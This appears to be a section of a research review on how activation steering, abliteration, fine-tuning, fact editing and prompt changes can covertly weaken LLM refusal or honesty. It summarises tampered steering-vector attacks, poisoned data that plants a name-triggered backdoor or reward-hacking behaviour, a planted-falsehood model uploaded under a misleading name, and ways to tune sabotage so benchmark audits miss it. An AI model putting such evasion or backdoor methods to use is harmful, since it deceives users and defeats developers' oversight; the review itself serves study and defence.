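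## Studies of unintended and hidden effects of steering

Steering usually changes more than the behaviour it targets. Side effects can expose a saboteur, because users or testers may notice them and look for the cause. But some of the worst side effects don't show up in the tests that developers run most often. Most of this evidence, too, concerns safety refusal rather than honesty.

### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

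*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that steering chat models in random directions, which have no intended meaning, made them comply with some harmful requests. Without steering, the models complied with none of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Random steering raised compliance to between 1 and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests, compliance was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The AI judge counted garbled replies as safe, so cases where steering merely broke the model do not raise these figures.

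The steering was mild by the usual measure, since it lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by less than 1%.

Steering with SAE features did about as much damage as steering with random vectors. The researchers tested 1,000 features in Llama, and the average compliance rate was again 4.6%. Of these features, 817 made the model comply with at least one harmful request, and 353 with at least five. The most harmful feature made it comply with 35, although its label described verbs that express possibility. A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it would otherwise have refused.

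A feature that worked on one request usually failed on others, even within the same category of harm. This makes the damage easy to miss. If a vector makes a model comply with 4.6% of harmful requests, a tester who tries five will see only refusals about 79% of the time. With an abliterated model, the tester would almost always see the problem in the same short test.

These results also qualify the earlier point that ordinary users can't change a model's activations. The company Goodfire offered a public service for steering Llama 3.1 8B with SAE features, and Korznikov and colleagues used it to amplify a feature labelled "brand identity". When they asked for a scam email, the model's reply began with a refusal but then included the email. The researchers also showed that someone with this kind of access could combine weak vectors into a stronger one without seeing the model's weights.

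### Overlap with the refusal direction

One possible explanation is that steering vectors happen to point partly against refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested this in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Its vectors came from pairs of answers that differed in a trait such as sycophancy, openness or a tendency to invent facts. The researchers steered the models with each vector and gave them the JailbreakBench requests, either plain or with one of two simple jailbreaks.

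On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points, but some effects were larger. In Qwen2.5 14B, a vector for "self-awareness" raised the rate from 4% to 42%. With jailbreaks, the changes ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, while steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them less successful.

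A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts these effects better than the name of its trait does. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85 to 91% of the variation in its effect under one of the jailbreaks. Vectors pointing against the refusal direction raised attack success, and those pointing along it lowered it. The same overlap had a larger effect in larger Qwen models, but it didn't predict a vector's effect in the smallest one.

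This seems to conflict with *The Rogue Scalpel*, which found cosines near zero between harmful SAE features and a refusal direction. Random vectors should also have almost no overlap with that direction, because the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions and the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured a similar spread, 0.014, between random directions and a steering vector in Qwen3-14B. A random vector therefore barely moves the activations along the refusal direction, yet it sometimes stops the model from refusing.

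Overlap with the refusal direction can't be the whole cause, even for the trait vectors. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* removed the part of each vector that lay along that direction, and the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15 to 25% in most models. The paper suggests that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

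The two studies may be compatible. Any large enough disturbance might occasionally stop a model from refusing, which would explain why models comply a few percent of the time under random steering. Overlap could then determine which trait vectors have much larger effects, especially when a jailbreak has already weakened refusal. Neither study tested this explanation.

A saboteur who steers a model towards flattery or making things up may therefore also change how it responds to harmful requests. This change might give them away, but it could make the model either more or less likely to refuse, and it may be small unless the tester uses jailbreaks. Vectors that strengthen refusal are easier for ordinary users to notice. One vector along the refusal direction made Qwen models refuse harmless requests much more often.

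### An apparent improvement

A common reason for steering is to reduce refusals of harmless requests, which users complain about. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five methods for reducing these refusals on four small chat models. They measured whether the models became more helpful, kept their general abilities, and still refused harmful requests with and without jailbreaks.

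The table shows percentages before and after steering with a method designed to protect safety. The method finds a direction for needless refusals, makes it perpendicular to the direction for justified refusals, and then ablates it.

| Model | Complied with harmless but suspicious-looking requests | MMLU | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
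| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The first three columns suggest that steering worked. The problem appears only in the last column, where results got worse for every method in every model, by 5 to 30 percentage points. One of the other methods also cut Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points, which a tester would notice, but the rest left general ability mostly intact.

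As in the earlier experiments on refusal, jailbreaks made the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. According to Goyal and Daumé, this is why a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar problem with vectors learned from harmless data, including vectors for producing output in a standard data format. These vectors made models less likely to begin a reply with a refusal, and jailbreaks succeeded more often.

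An employee could use this kind of steering to disguise sabotage. If they installed a vector that reduced needless refusals, users would see a more helpful model and the usual benchmarks would barely change. Even if someone later discovered that the vector also weakened the model's resistance to jailbreaks, it would look like an honest mistake, since researchers trying to protect safety got the same result.

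### A large change that MMLU missed

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap between a capability score and safety. It studied a method that applies steering only during fine-tuning. If a developer has to train a model on data that might teach it to invent facts, they add a vector for inventing facts during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already produces this tendency, training should build less of it into the weights.

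The researchers trained three models on data full of invented facts, with steering of various strengths. They then measured attack success on HarmBench and scored how strongly each model tended to invent facts. Without steering, these scores were between 89 and 100%.

| Model | Attack success: no steering → strongest steering | Tendency to invent facts under the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
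| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering reduced attack success by 39 to 85 points, while MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths. Someone who looked only at MMLU would not have known that the models had become much safer, and could also miss an equally large change that made them less safe.

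Steering also affected refusal much more than the tendency it was supposed to prevent, perhaps partly because the training data had already damaged refusal. When Tang and colleagues trained the same models on sycophantic data instead, attack success without steering was only 8%, 20% and 48%. Steering against invention may therefore have prevented damage from the data more than it added new protection.

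One safety test isn't enough either. After HarmBench attack success had fallen close to zero, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25 to 43% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, which are of a different kind. In the sycophancy experiments, the two tests gave conflicting results about whether safety had improved. For Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench attack success ended where it started, at 48%, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

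Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in attack success, which is large and consistent.

These experiments suggest that inventing facts and refusing harmful requests rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. If so, a saboteur who steered a finished model towards inventing facts might also weaken its refusal, and testing the model with harmful requests might reveal the sabotage. But Tang and colleagues didn't measure refusal when they steered finished models.

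### How far behaviour can move within a benchmark limit

Someone who wants to steer a model without lowering its benchmark scores can adjust the steering strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studied the trade-off between changing a model's behaviour and preserving its capabilities, which the paper calls a behaviour-capability frontier. The aim was to find usable settings for legitimate steering, but a saboteur would face the same trade-off.

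Raj protected three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. For each behaviour, the procedure picks the strength a that changes the behaviour most while satisfying

L_k(a) ≥ −ε for every protected benchmark k

Here ε is the permitted loss of accuracy, and L_k(a) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change on benchmark k. If ε is 3 points and the interval for MMLU runs from −2.5 to +0.5, the setting is allowed. An interval from −4 to 0 would rule it out, even though the midpoint, −2, is within the permitted loss. Raj then tested the chosen settings, unchanged, on new questions.

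The experiments covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and inventing facts, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj steered each behaviour up and down, which gave 56 combinations. With a permitted loss of 1 point, only 24 combinations had a usable setting, and 9 of those held up on the new questions. With 3 points, 55 had a usable setting and 40 held up. With 5 points, all 56 had one and 43 held up.

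A setting passed only if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and the loss of accuracy on each of the three benchmarks stayed within the limit. At the 1-point limit, settings nearly always met the behaviour condition, and most failures came from the benchmarks. Some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than a real loss of accuracy, because the procedure requires strong evidence that accuracy hasn't fallen by more than the limit.

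Across the chosen settings, steering changed the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour by an average of 12 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size barely changed it. Steering can therefore change behaviour moderately while scores on three common benchmarks stay within a few points of their original values.

Abilities outside the protected set declined more. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K's math problems fell by 10.2 points on average, though Raj used 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average, and by more under stronger steering.

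A saboteur who knows which benchmarks a company runs could use the same procedure to keep the model's scores within their normal range. The company would have a better chance of noticing the sabotage if it also ran tests that the saboteur didn't know about. In these experiments, even a common mathematics test might have been enough in some cases.

### Does this work for honesty?

Raj also tested untruthfulness directly. The vectors for inventing facts came from pairs of answers in which one answer made something up or accepted a false premise. Raj applied them, still at the 3-point limit, to 150 two-choice TruthfulQA questions that had not been used to choose the settings.

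Steering towards invention raised the probability of the false answer in all four models, by 7.5 percentage points in Llama 2 and by 3.5 to 3.7 points in the others. All four confidence intervals excluded zero. Steering the other way worked in three of the four models.

This is probably the closest these studies come to showing a hidden loss of honesty. The steering strength was chosen to protect scores on three standard benchmarks, but the models still became less truthful on a new test. However, the effect was small, and a company that ran TruthfulQA itself might notice the change in Llama 2.

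The effect carried over only partly to answers in the models' own words. Raj gave each model 24 open questions and had another AI model score how much the models made up in their answers, from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering against invention seemed to increase it as much as steering towards it. Steering did change sycophancy as intended. The average sycophancy score was 1.35 when steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering towards it.

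When steered towards invention, Llama 3.1 failed to finish its answer to 5 of the 24 open-ended questions, even after Raj doubled the length limit. Two-choice questions can't reveal this fault. Someone who chose a steering strength only from multiple-choice results could therefore install a change that preserved the model's benchmark scores but that users would quickly notice in conversation.

### A shared dataset with a hidden effect

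The side effects described so far were all accidental. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) produced one deliberately. In their scenario, the attacker supplies steering vectors and wants other people's models to stop refusing harmful requests.

The supplier publishes a package for a harmless purpose, such as making a model answer in Spanish. It contains the pairs of texts used to compute a steering vector, the vector itself, a recommended strength, and a certificate showing that the vector came from those texts. The attacker has tampered with the texts so that the vector also steers the model away from refusing. The attacker needs access to the target model's weights to do this, so open-weight models are the realistic targets.

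A careful user might make three checks before installing the vector:

- Recompute the vector from the texts. The result matches, because the supplier computed it correctly.
- Read the texts. They look natural and have nothing to do with harmful requests.
- Try the vector on harmless prompts. The model answers in Spanish, as advertised.

The researchers tested the attack on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for Spanish, French, lowercase letters and bold text. They gave the steered models 100 harmful requests and compared the tampered vectors with untampered ones at the same strength. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each reply was harmful.

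Attack success rates with the tampered vectors ranged from 20% to 55% across the eight combinations, 19 to 51 percentage points higher than with the honest vectors. The largest increase was for lowercase letters in Llama, from 4% to 55%. With the honest vectors, the rate stayed below 11% in seven of the eight combinations.

On harmless prompts, the tampered vectors produced the intended style about as well as the untampered ones. The rate at which the models followed that style changed by at most 11 percentage points, and the largest changes were improvements. One package would have failed the user's third check, because even the untampered vector for lowercase letters worked only 14% of the time in Gemma.

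Reading the texts more thoroughly didn't help much. A leading commercial model, asked to screen them for harmful content or signs of tampering, flagged only 17 of the 960 tampered texts, or about 2%. It flagged none of the honest texts and all 128 of the openly harmful prompts used to calibrate it. The attacker could run the same screen in advance and replace anything it flagged.

This attack answers one of the questions about added risk fairly well. Checking a file hash would miss it, as it would miss any steering, and the user installs the vector voluntarily. But a few harmful requests would often expose the attack. If it succeeds 55% of the time, five harmful requests in a row would all get safe replies only about 2% of the time. At a 20% success rate, that would happen about a third of the time.

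### Removing the hidden part

The researchers also tested a defence that removes the refusal direction from a steering vector before anyone uses it. In the toy model, suppose the refusal direction is now r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an untampered vector for Spanish is (0, 0, 5). A tampered version might be (−1.8, −2.4, 5), which contains −3r and so steers the model away from refusing. Removing the −3r leaves (0, 0, 5), which still makes the model answer in Spanish.

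In the experiments, the defence eliminated about 82% of the extra attack success on average. The rate at which the models followed the intended style changed by at most 9 points. The defence had almost no effect on honest vectors, so a user could apply it routinely.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, the same operation reduced accidental damage by only about 15 to 25%. The difference makes sense if accidental damage comes from many directions, since this attacker targeted the same direction that the defence removes.

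An attacker who knew about the defence might try to keep the overlap small. The researchers tested this on the combination where the attack had worked best, assuming the defender rejects any vector whose cosine with the anti-refusal direction exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.10, attack success fell from 55% to 5.7%, slightly above the 4.3% for the honest vector. Looser limits, up to 0.30, let the attacker regain at most 9% of the lost effect.

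This is good evidence for the defence, but it comes from one model and one kind of vector. The adaptive attacker also kept targeting the same refusal direction. Models can have several refusal directions, so an attacker might do better by targeting another one.

None of these experiments tested honesty. In principle, an attacker could design a vector that is supposed to make a model answer in Spanish but also secretly stops it from admitting when it doesn't know something. This might be harder to achieve, because directions that represent missing knowledge control models' behavior inconsistently.

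If it did work, removing the refusal direction would give only partial protection. If the hidden part points along an abstention direction whose cosine with the refusal direction is c, the defence removes a share c² of the push against abstention. That share would be only about 4% with the cosine of 0.19 that Itai and colleagues measured, and 49 to 62% with the cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found.

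Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend testing shared vectors on harmful requests as well as harmless ones. To find a hidden loss of abstention, users would also have to ask the model about things that don't exist.

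## Comparisons with fine-tuning, fact editing and changed prompts

Interpretability adds risk only where it beats other ways of changing a model, such as retraining it, planting false facts in it or rewriting its instructions. Researchers have compared these methods on refusal, single facts and conversation topics, but hardly ever on honesty.

### Fine-tuning

According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can erode a model's refusals, and that even harmless training data can do it. The 2026 paper tested this on models that had received a new kind of safety training. Further training on 400 conversations removed the new safety behaviour, even when none of the conversations was harmful. The behaviour may have been unusually easy to remove, because the safety training was a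 small update to a model without refusals.

Abliteration takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. According to Young, it needs a few hundred prompts, one graphics processor and no training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that it also degraded a model's answers to harmless open-ended questions less than fine-tuning did. For someone who only wants a model without refusals, interpretability therefore requires somewhat fewer resources and produces a slightly better model.

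Abliteration offers an attacker more when the developer has prepared for fine-tuning but not for abliteration. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that abliteration got past safeguards against harmful fine-tuning in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It worked much better than prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. Prefilling raised attack success by single digits at best. An attacker who ran only a fifth of the usual search for a good edit still got 60% of the full attack success on average.

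Fine-tuning requires less access, since some companies let customers fine-tune closed models without seeing the weights. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that harmful data corrupted GPT models despite the fine-tuning service's moderation systems. It also reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily. By contrast, weak evidence suggests that steering models to bluff has smaller effects in larger models.

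### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning can change far more than its user intends. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with deliberate security holes, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

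One of the researchers described the controls in a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on insecure code caused almost none if the prompts had asked for insecure code. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so a few harmful test questions would probably not reveal its misalignment.

The spread is a problem for a saboteur who wants to corrupt only one subject, because strange answers on other subjects attract attention. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that general misalignment fits the training data better than the narrow kind and is more stable. But a model can learn the narrow kind if the training also penalises drift from its original behaviour. A careful saboteur could therefore limit the spread with extra work.

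In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found another way to make the change selective. They used a copy of Qwen3-8B that always answered in German to generate 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that an unaltered copy had generated for other users. A model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

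Their explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always appeared together in the original lists, and training links the German to the task, so it doesn't show up in conversation. The added lists contain the same task without the name or any trace of German, so only the name can account for the German. The model then responds to the name wherever it appears.

The effect also occurred with misbehaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming how its work was graded, under an instruction to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that instruction, about as often as before training. When only 20% of the training data was poisoned, the rate under the same instruction was 15.7%, and there was no increase under an ordinary instruction.

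A company that tests suspicious data separately could therefore clear it and then create the backdoor by mixing it with good data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude write training data that passed a safety screen but still made a small model misaligned.

Fine-tuning and steering can also work together. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and subtracted the original model's average activations from theirs. It then added the resulting vectors to the original model. Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, described such control on the 80,000 Hours podcast as "a knob which we can turn to just increase evil or decrease it". With this method, a saboteur fine-tunes once and gets a vector that can be switched off.

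Steering a model toward untruthfulness may require careful adjustment of the steering strength. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) took an activation direction from models trained on wrong answers and added it to honest models. In a pilot, the effects were negligible or differed between models, so the researchers changed how they set the strength.

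### Writing a false fact into the weights

Fact editing is the closest precedent for turning interpretability into sabotage. Researchers studying where a model stores facts traced many of them to particular matrices in its middle layers. They then developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one of those matrices to replace one fact with another. They intended it to correct outdated information.

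In a simplified account, a layer turns a subject into a vector k, called a key, and multiplies it by a matrix W. The result, Wk, contains what the model recalls about the subject. To make the model recall v′ instead, the editor changes the matrix:

W becomes W + (v′ − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix maps k exactly to v′. It maps any key perpendicular to k to the same output as before, because that key's dot product with k is zero.

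Suppose that W originally leaves every vector unchanged, that k is (1, 1) and that v′ is (1, 3). After the edit, (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), while (1, −1) stays the same. But the key (1, 0), which partly overlaps with k, becomes (1, 1), so the edit has accidentally changed another fact. ROME uses statistics about other keys to reduce such accidents, but it can't rule them out.

In 2023, two Mithril Security employees, Huynh and Hardouin, used ROME to make an open-weight model, GPT-J-6B, answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. *PoisonGPT* describes how they uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of the real developer's name, EleutherAI. The AI Incident Database notes that the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI, but didn't reveal that the model would spread disinformation.

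The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, since ToxiGen is about hate speech, not the moon landing. Mithril was also promoting its own product for tracing where models come from. Still, the demonstration showed that someone could plant a chosen lie in a working model and distribute the model under a misleading name.

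Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) tested the idea much more thoroughly in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. They planted false medical statements, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar, by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. Across 1,025 statements, the models became much more likely to give the false answer, even when the researchers reworded the question. The models' perplexity on ordinary text didn't change.

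Han and colleagues also compared this fact-editing method with fine-tuning a single layer on the same false statements. Fact editing did better on all four measures: giving the false answer, giving it when the question was reworded, applying it to related questions, and leaving unrelated answers unchanged. This is one of the few direct comparisons of selectivity, but fine-tuning more of the model on more varied examples might have done better.

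The edits were less reliable on exam questions. When the researchers planted statements related to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Llama 3 8B changed its answers to only 36% of them. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Side effects and traces of fact editing

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that ROME is less precise than the early demonstrations suggested. The table shows how often three models gave the planted answer and how often they kept their original answers to unrelated questions.

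| Model | Gave the planted answer, before → after | Kept unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22% → 99% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% → 87% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% → 99% | 41% |

This barely showed up on general benchmarks, possibly because the questions about unrelated facts were closer to the edited facts than the benchmark questions were. After misinformation edits, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 62.2 to 61.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 33.0 to 31.9 on NaturalQuestions. Fine-tuning the model on misinformation didn't lower either score, so fact editing has no special advantage on such benchmarks.

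Edited models also have trouble reasoning from planted facts. In a separate test, Llama 3 8B recalled every planted fact, but its answers followed from those facts on only 21% of questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Someone who asked follow-up questions could therefore catch the model contradicting itself.

WISE was the most selective method Mao and colleagues tested. It stores new facts in a separate memory and uses that memory when a question is about them. It planted 99 to 100% of the facts and changed no unrelated answers. WISE works without finding where the original model stores a fact, so interpretability isn't the only way to plant a precise lie. But the extra memory has to be distributed with the model, and an inspector might notice it.

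Edits to the weights leave traces too. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell edited facts from unedited ones using a model's activations and output probabilities. Mao and colleagues confirmed that such classifiers can work well but found that they generalise poorly to editing methods they weren't trained on. An inspector also has to guess which facts to check.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, identified the planted answer from the altered weights, without seeing the question or the original matrix. Their method was correct in 99% of cases in GPT2-XL, 96% in Llama 3 8B and 91% in Qwen2.5 7B. They needed hundreds of edited matrices to train it.

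ROME's edits were also partly reversible. The edited weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and the planted fact tends to dominate the strongest ones. Removing those patterns restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases in GPT2-XL, 80% in Llama and 63% in Qwen. Mao and colleagues had considered such edits difficult to undo without the original weights. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed chosen edits while keeping others, so a company could undo sabotage without losing legitimate corrections.

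### Changing the prompt

Changing a model's hidden instructions takes no research, and employees at a company have already done it without permission. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering and fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It tested how well each method made the models mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while following an unrelated instruction.

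An AI judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5 overall. A reply that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall, so a method can't do well by inserting the concept into nonsensical text.

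| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| Best steering method, with a specially trained vector | 0.543 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Steering with SAE features | 0.165 |

Prompting's score also rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the SAE features did equally badly in both. As with missing knowledge, detecting a concept was much easier than controlling it. Differences of averages were among the best methods for detecting concepts in a text, but they steered poorly.

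Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench's comparison was unfair to SAE features, many of which had poor labels. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using tagged posts from online forums and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, SAE steering did about as well as AxBench's less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. They tested different concepts from AxBench, and the new labels also improved prompting, so only part of the improvement comes from steering itself.

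Neither study tested honesty, where the ranking may differ. Developers train models to follow instructions, which favours prompting, but they also train them not to make things up. That may be why steering worked better than prompting when Bas and Novak tried to make a model invent facts, although steering also made the answers less coherent.

Prompts are better than steering vectors at planting a particular lie. Mao and colleagues put false facts in prompts to GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and the models repeated 91 to 95% of them, depending on the method. The attacker needed no access to the weights. But hidden instructions are written in ordinary language, unlike a steering vector, so any colleague who reads them can see what they do.

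### The methods side by side

The table summarises what each method requires and leaves behind.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Best suited to | Traces | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Text sent to the model | Minutes of writing | Topics, roles and chosen false claims | Readable text | Delete the text |
| Run-time steering | Software that runs the model | Finding a direction and a strength that work | General tendencies | A vector or extra code, but an unchanged weights file | Switch it off |
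| Abliteration | Weights | A few hundred prompts, no training | Removing refusal | Changed file hash; one direction missing from many matrices | Restore the original weights |
| Fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Often hundreds of examples or more, plus training | Almost any behaviour, including backdoors | Changed hash or an added file; training data | Restore the weights or remove the added file |
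| Fact editing with ROME | Weights | One example per fact | Single false facts | Changed hash; an unusual pattern in one matrix | Restore the weights, or partly reverse the edit |

Some low-compute forms of fine-tuning leave a model's original weights unchanged and produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights. An operator can load the adapter for some conversations and not for others. Fine-tuning with an adapter is therefore reversible, like steering, though the adapter must still be trained.

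### Does interpretability add much risk?

Jørgensen and Hansen think their method adds insignificant risk compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and Arditi and colleagues thought much the same about removing refusal. There is a strong case for this view, because anyone with the access needed for steering normally has an easier option. Prompts control topics better, fine-tuning can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger, and adapters are reversible, as steering is. Steering also needs trial and error and may garble the answers.

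In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite about fact editing. They concede that unaltered models already have biases and repeat falsehoods, but think edits can be more targeted and more severe. Many methods for finding bias and misinformation look for patterns across a model's answers, and a single planted falsehood may not create one.

Fact editing can also be fast and easy. One method, once set up, changes ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in under seven seconds. Another group used fact editing to install a backdoor in two minutes with 15 poisoned examples, and the backdoor survived later fine-tuning. Free software makes several of these methods available to people with little programming experience.

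The two sides are partly talking about different tools. Fact editing came out of interpretability research and has already made a precise kind of sabotage easier, so interpretability research does add to the risk. The evidence that SAE steering adds to it is much weaker.

Steering makes the most sense for an employee who can change the serving software but not the weights. If the company reviews the model's hidden instructions but not the code that handles activations, steering could be harder to notice than a changed prompt. Nobody has measured how often reviewers would catch either change.

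### Missing comparisons at equal harm

A fair comparison would set the same target for every method, such as making a model invent answers to 40% of the questions it would normally decline, and then measure each method's cost, its damage to other abilities and the chance that an auditor notices it. Without a common target, the results can mislead. If fine-tuning makes a model invent answers to 80% of these questions and steering only 40%, an auditor may catch the fine-tuned model more often simply because it invents more answers.

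None of the studies above does this for knowledge abstention or stated confidence. AxBench compares methods by their best overall scores instead of holding the change in behaviour constant. Han and colleagues gave their two methods the same false statements, but one method planted them more successfully, so the side effects were compared at different levels of harm. No test compares conditional steering with a fine-tuned backdoor on the same topic, although this would show whether steering gives a saboteur finer control.

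Results also depend on how researchers count successes. Young mentions a public test in which a search for stock phrases found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts, while an AI judge found more than 33. A gap that large could reverse the ranking of two methods if studies measured them differently.

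## What has happened outside the laboratory

People outside research already remove refusals from models on a large scale, and companies sell access to the modified models. There is far less evidence of anyone tampering with a model's honesty, and the clearest case required only a line of text.

### From a blog post to paid services

Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction in a blog post before others turned it into a tool. *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (Labonne, 13 June 2024) explained the method to hobbyists and linked to code they could run in a web browser. Labonne called refusal crucial for preventing misuse but argued that it also makes models less flexible. Later tools required even less understanding. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's Heretic, for example, automates the process, and "heretic" is now a common tag for models without refusals.

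Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Some of them may not be abliterated, since people can also remove refusals by fine-tuning and call the result uncensored.

People no longer need to download such a model to use it. Abliteration.ai sells access to GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, under the name "Abliterated Large v2". Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers the service to security testers, content moderators, researchers and government contractors. Customers can set their own rules for what the model may do. The company advertises that it retains no data by default, which appeals to customers who do sensitive work but would also make misuse harder to trace.

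Other companies also sell access to abliterated models. *RouterPlex prices five abliterated routes* (2026) describes a reseller that lists five abliterated options. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* sends each request to one of several providers and switches automatically if one is unavailable, so shutting down a single provider would not cut off the router's customers.

AllModels lists several providers' versions of GLM-5.3 under one name. If those providers edited the model differently, customers could unknowingly get answers from different checkpoints. In Fafuła's experiment with share prices, abliteration made one model more confident and another slightly less confident. The side effects of editing a paid model could therefore change from one request to the next, though nobody seems to have tested this.

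### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy forbids developing or distributing models meant to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). In early October 2026, the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its developer had openly advertised for offensive cyber operations.

Other models by the same developer stayed online, including another version of GLM-5.3 that the developer claimed would refuse only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader claimed to have successfully tested a version of GLM-5.3 on writing ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Both uploaders have a reason to exaggerate.

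A rule about a model's intended purpose is hard to enforce because the platform relies mostly on the uploader's description to determine that purpose. Someone can change the description and upload the same weights again.

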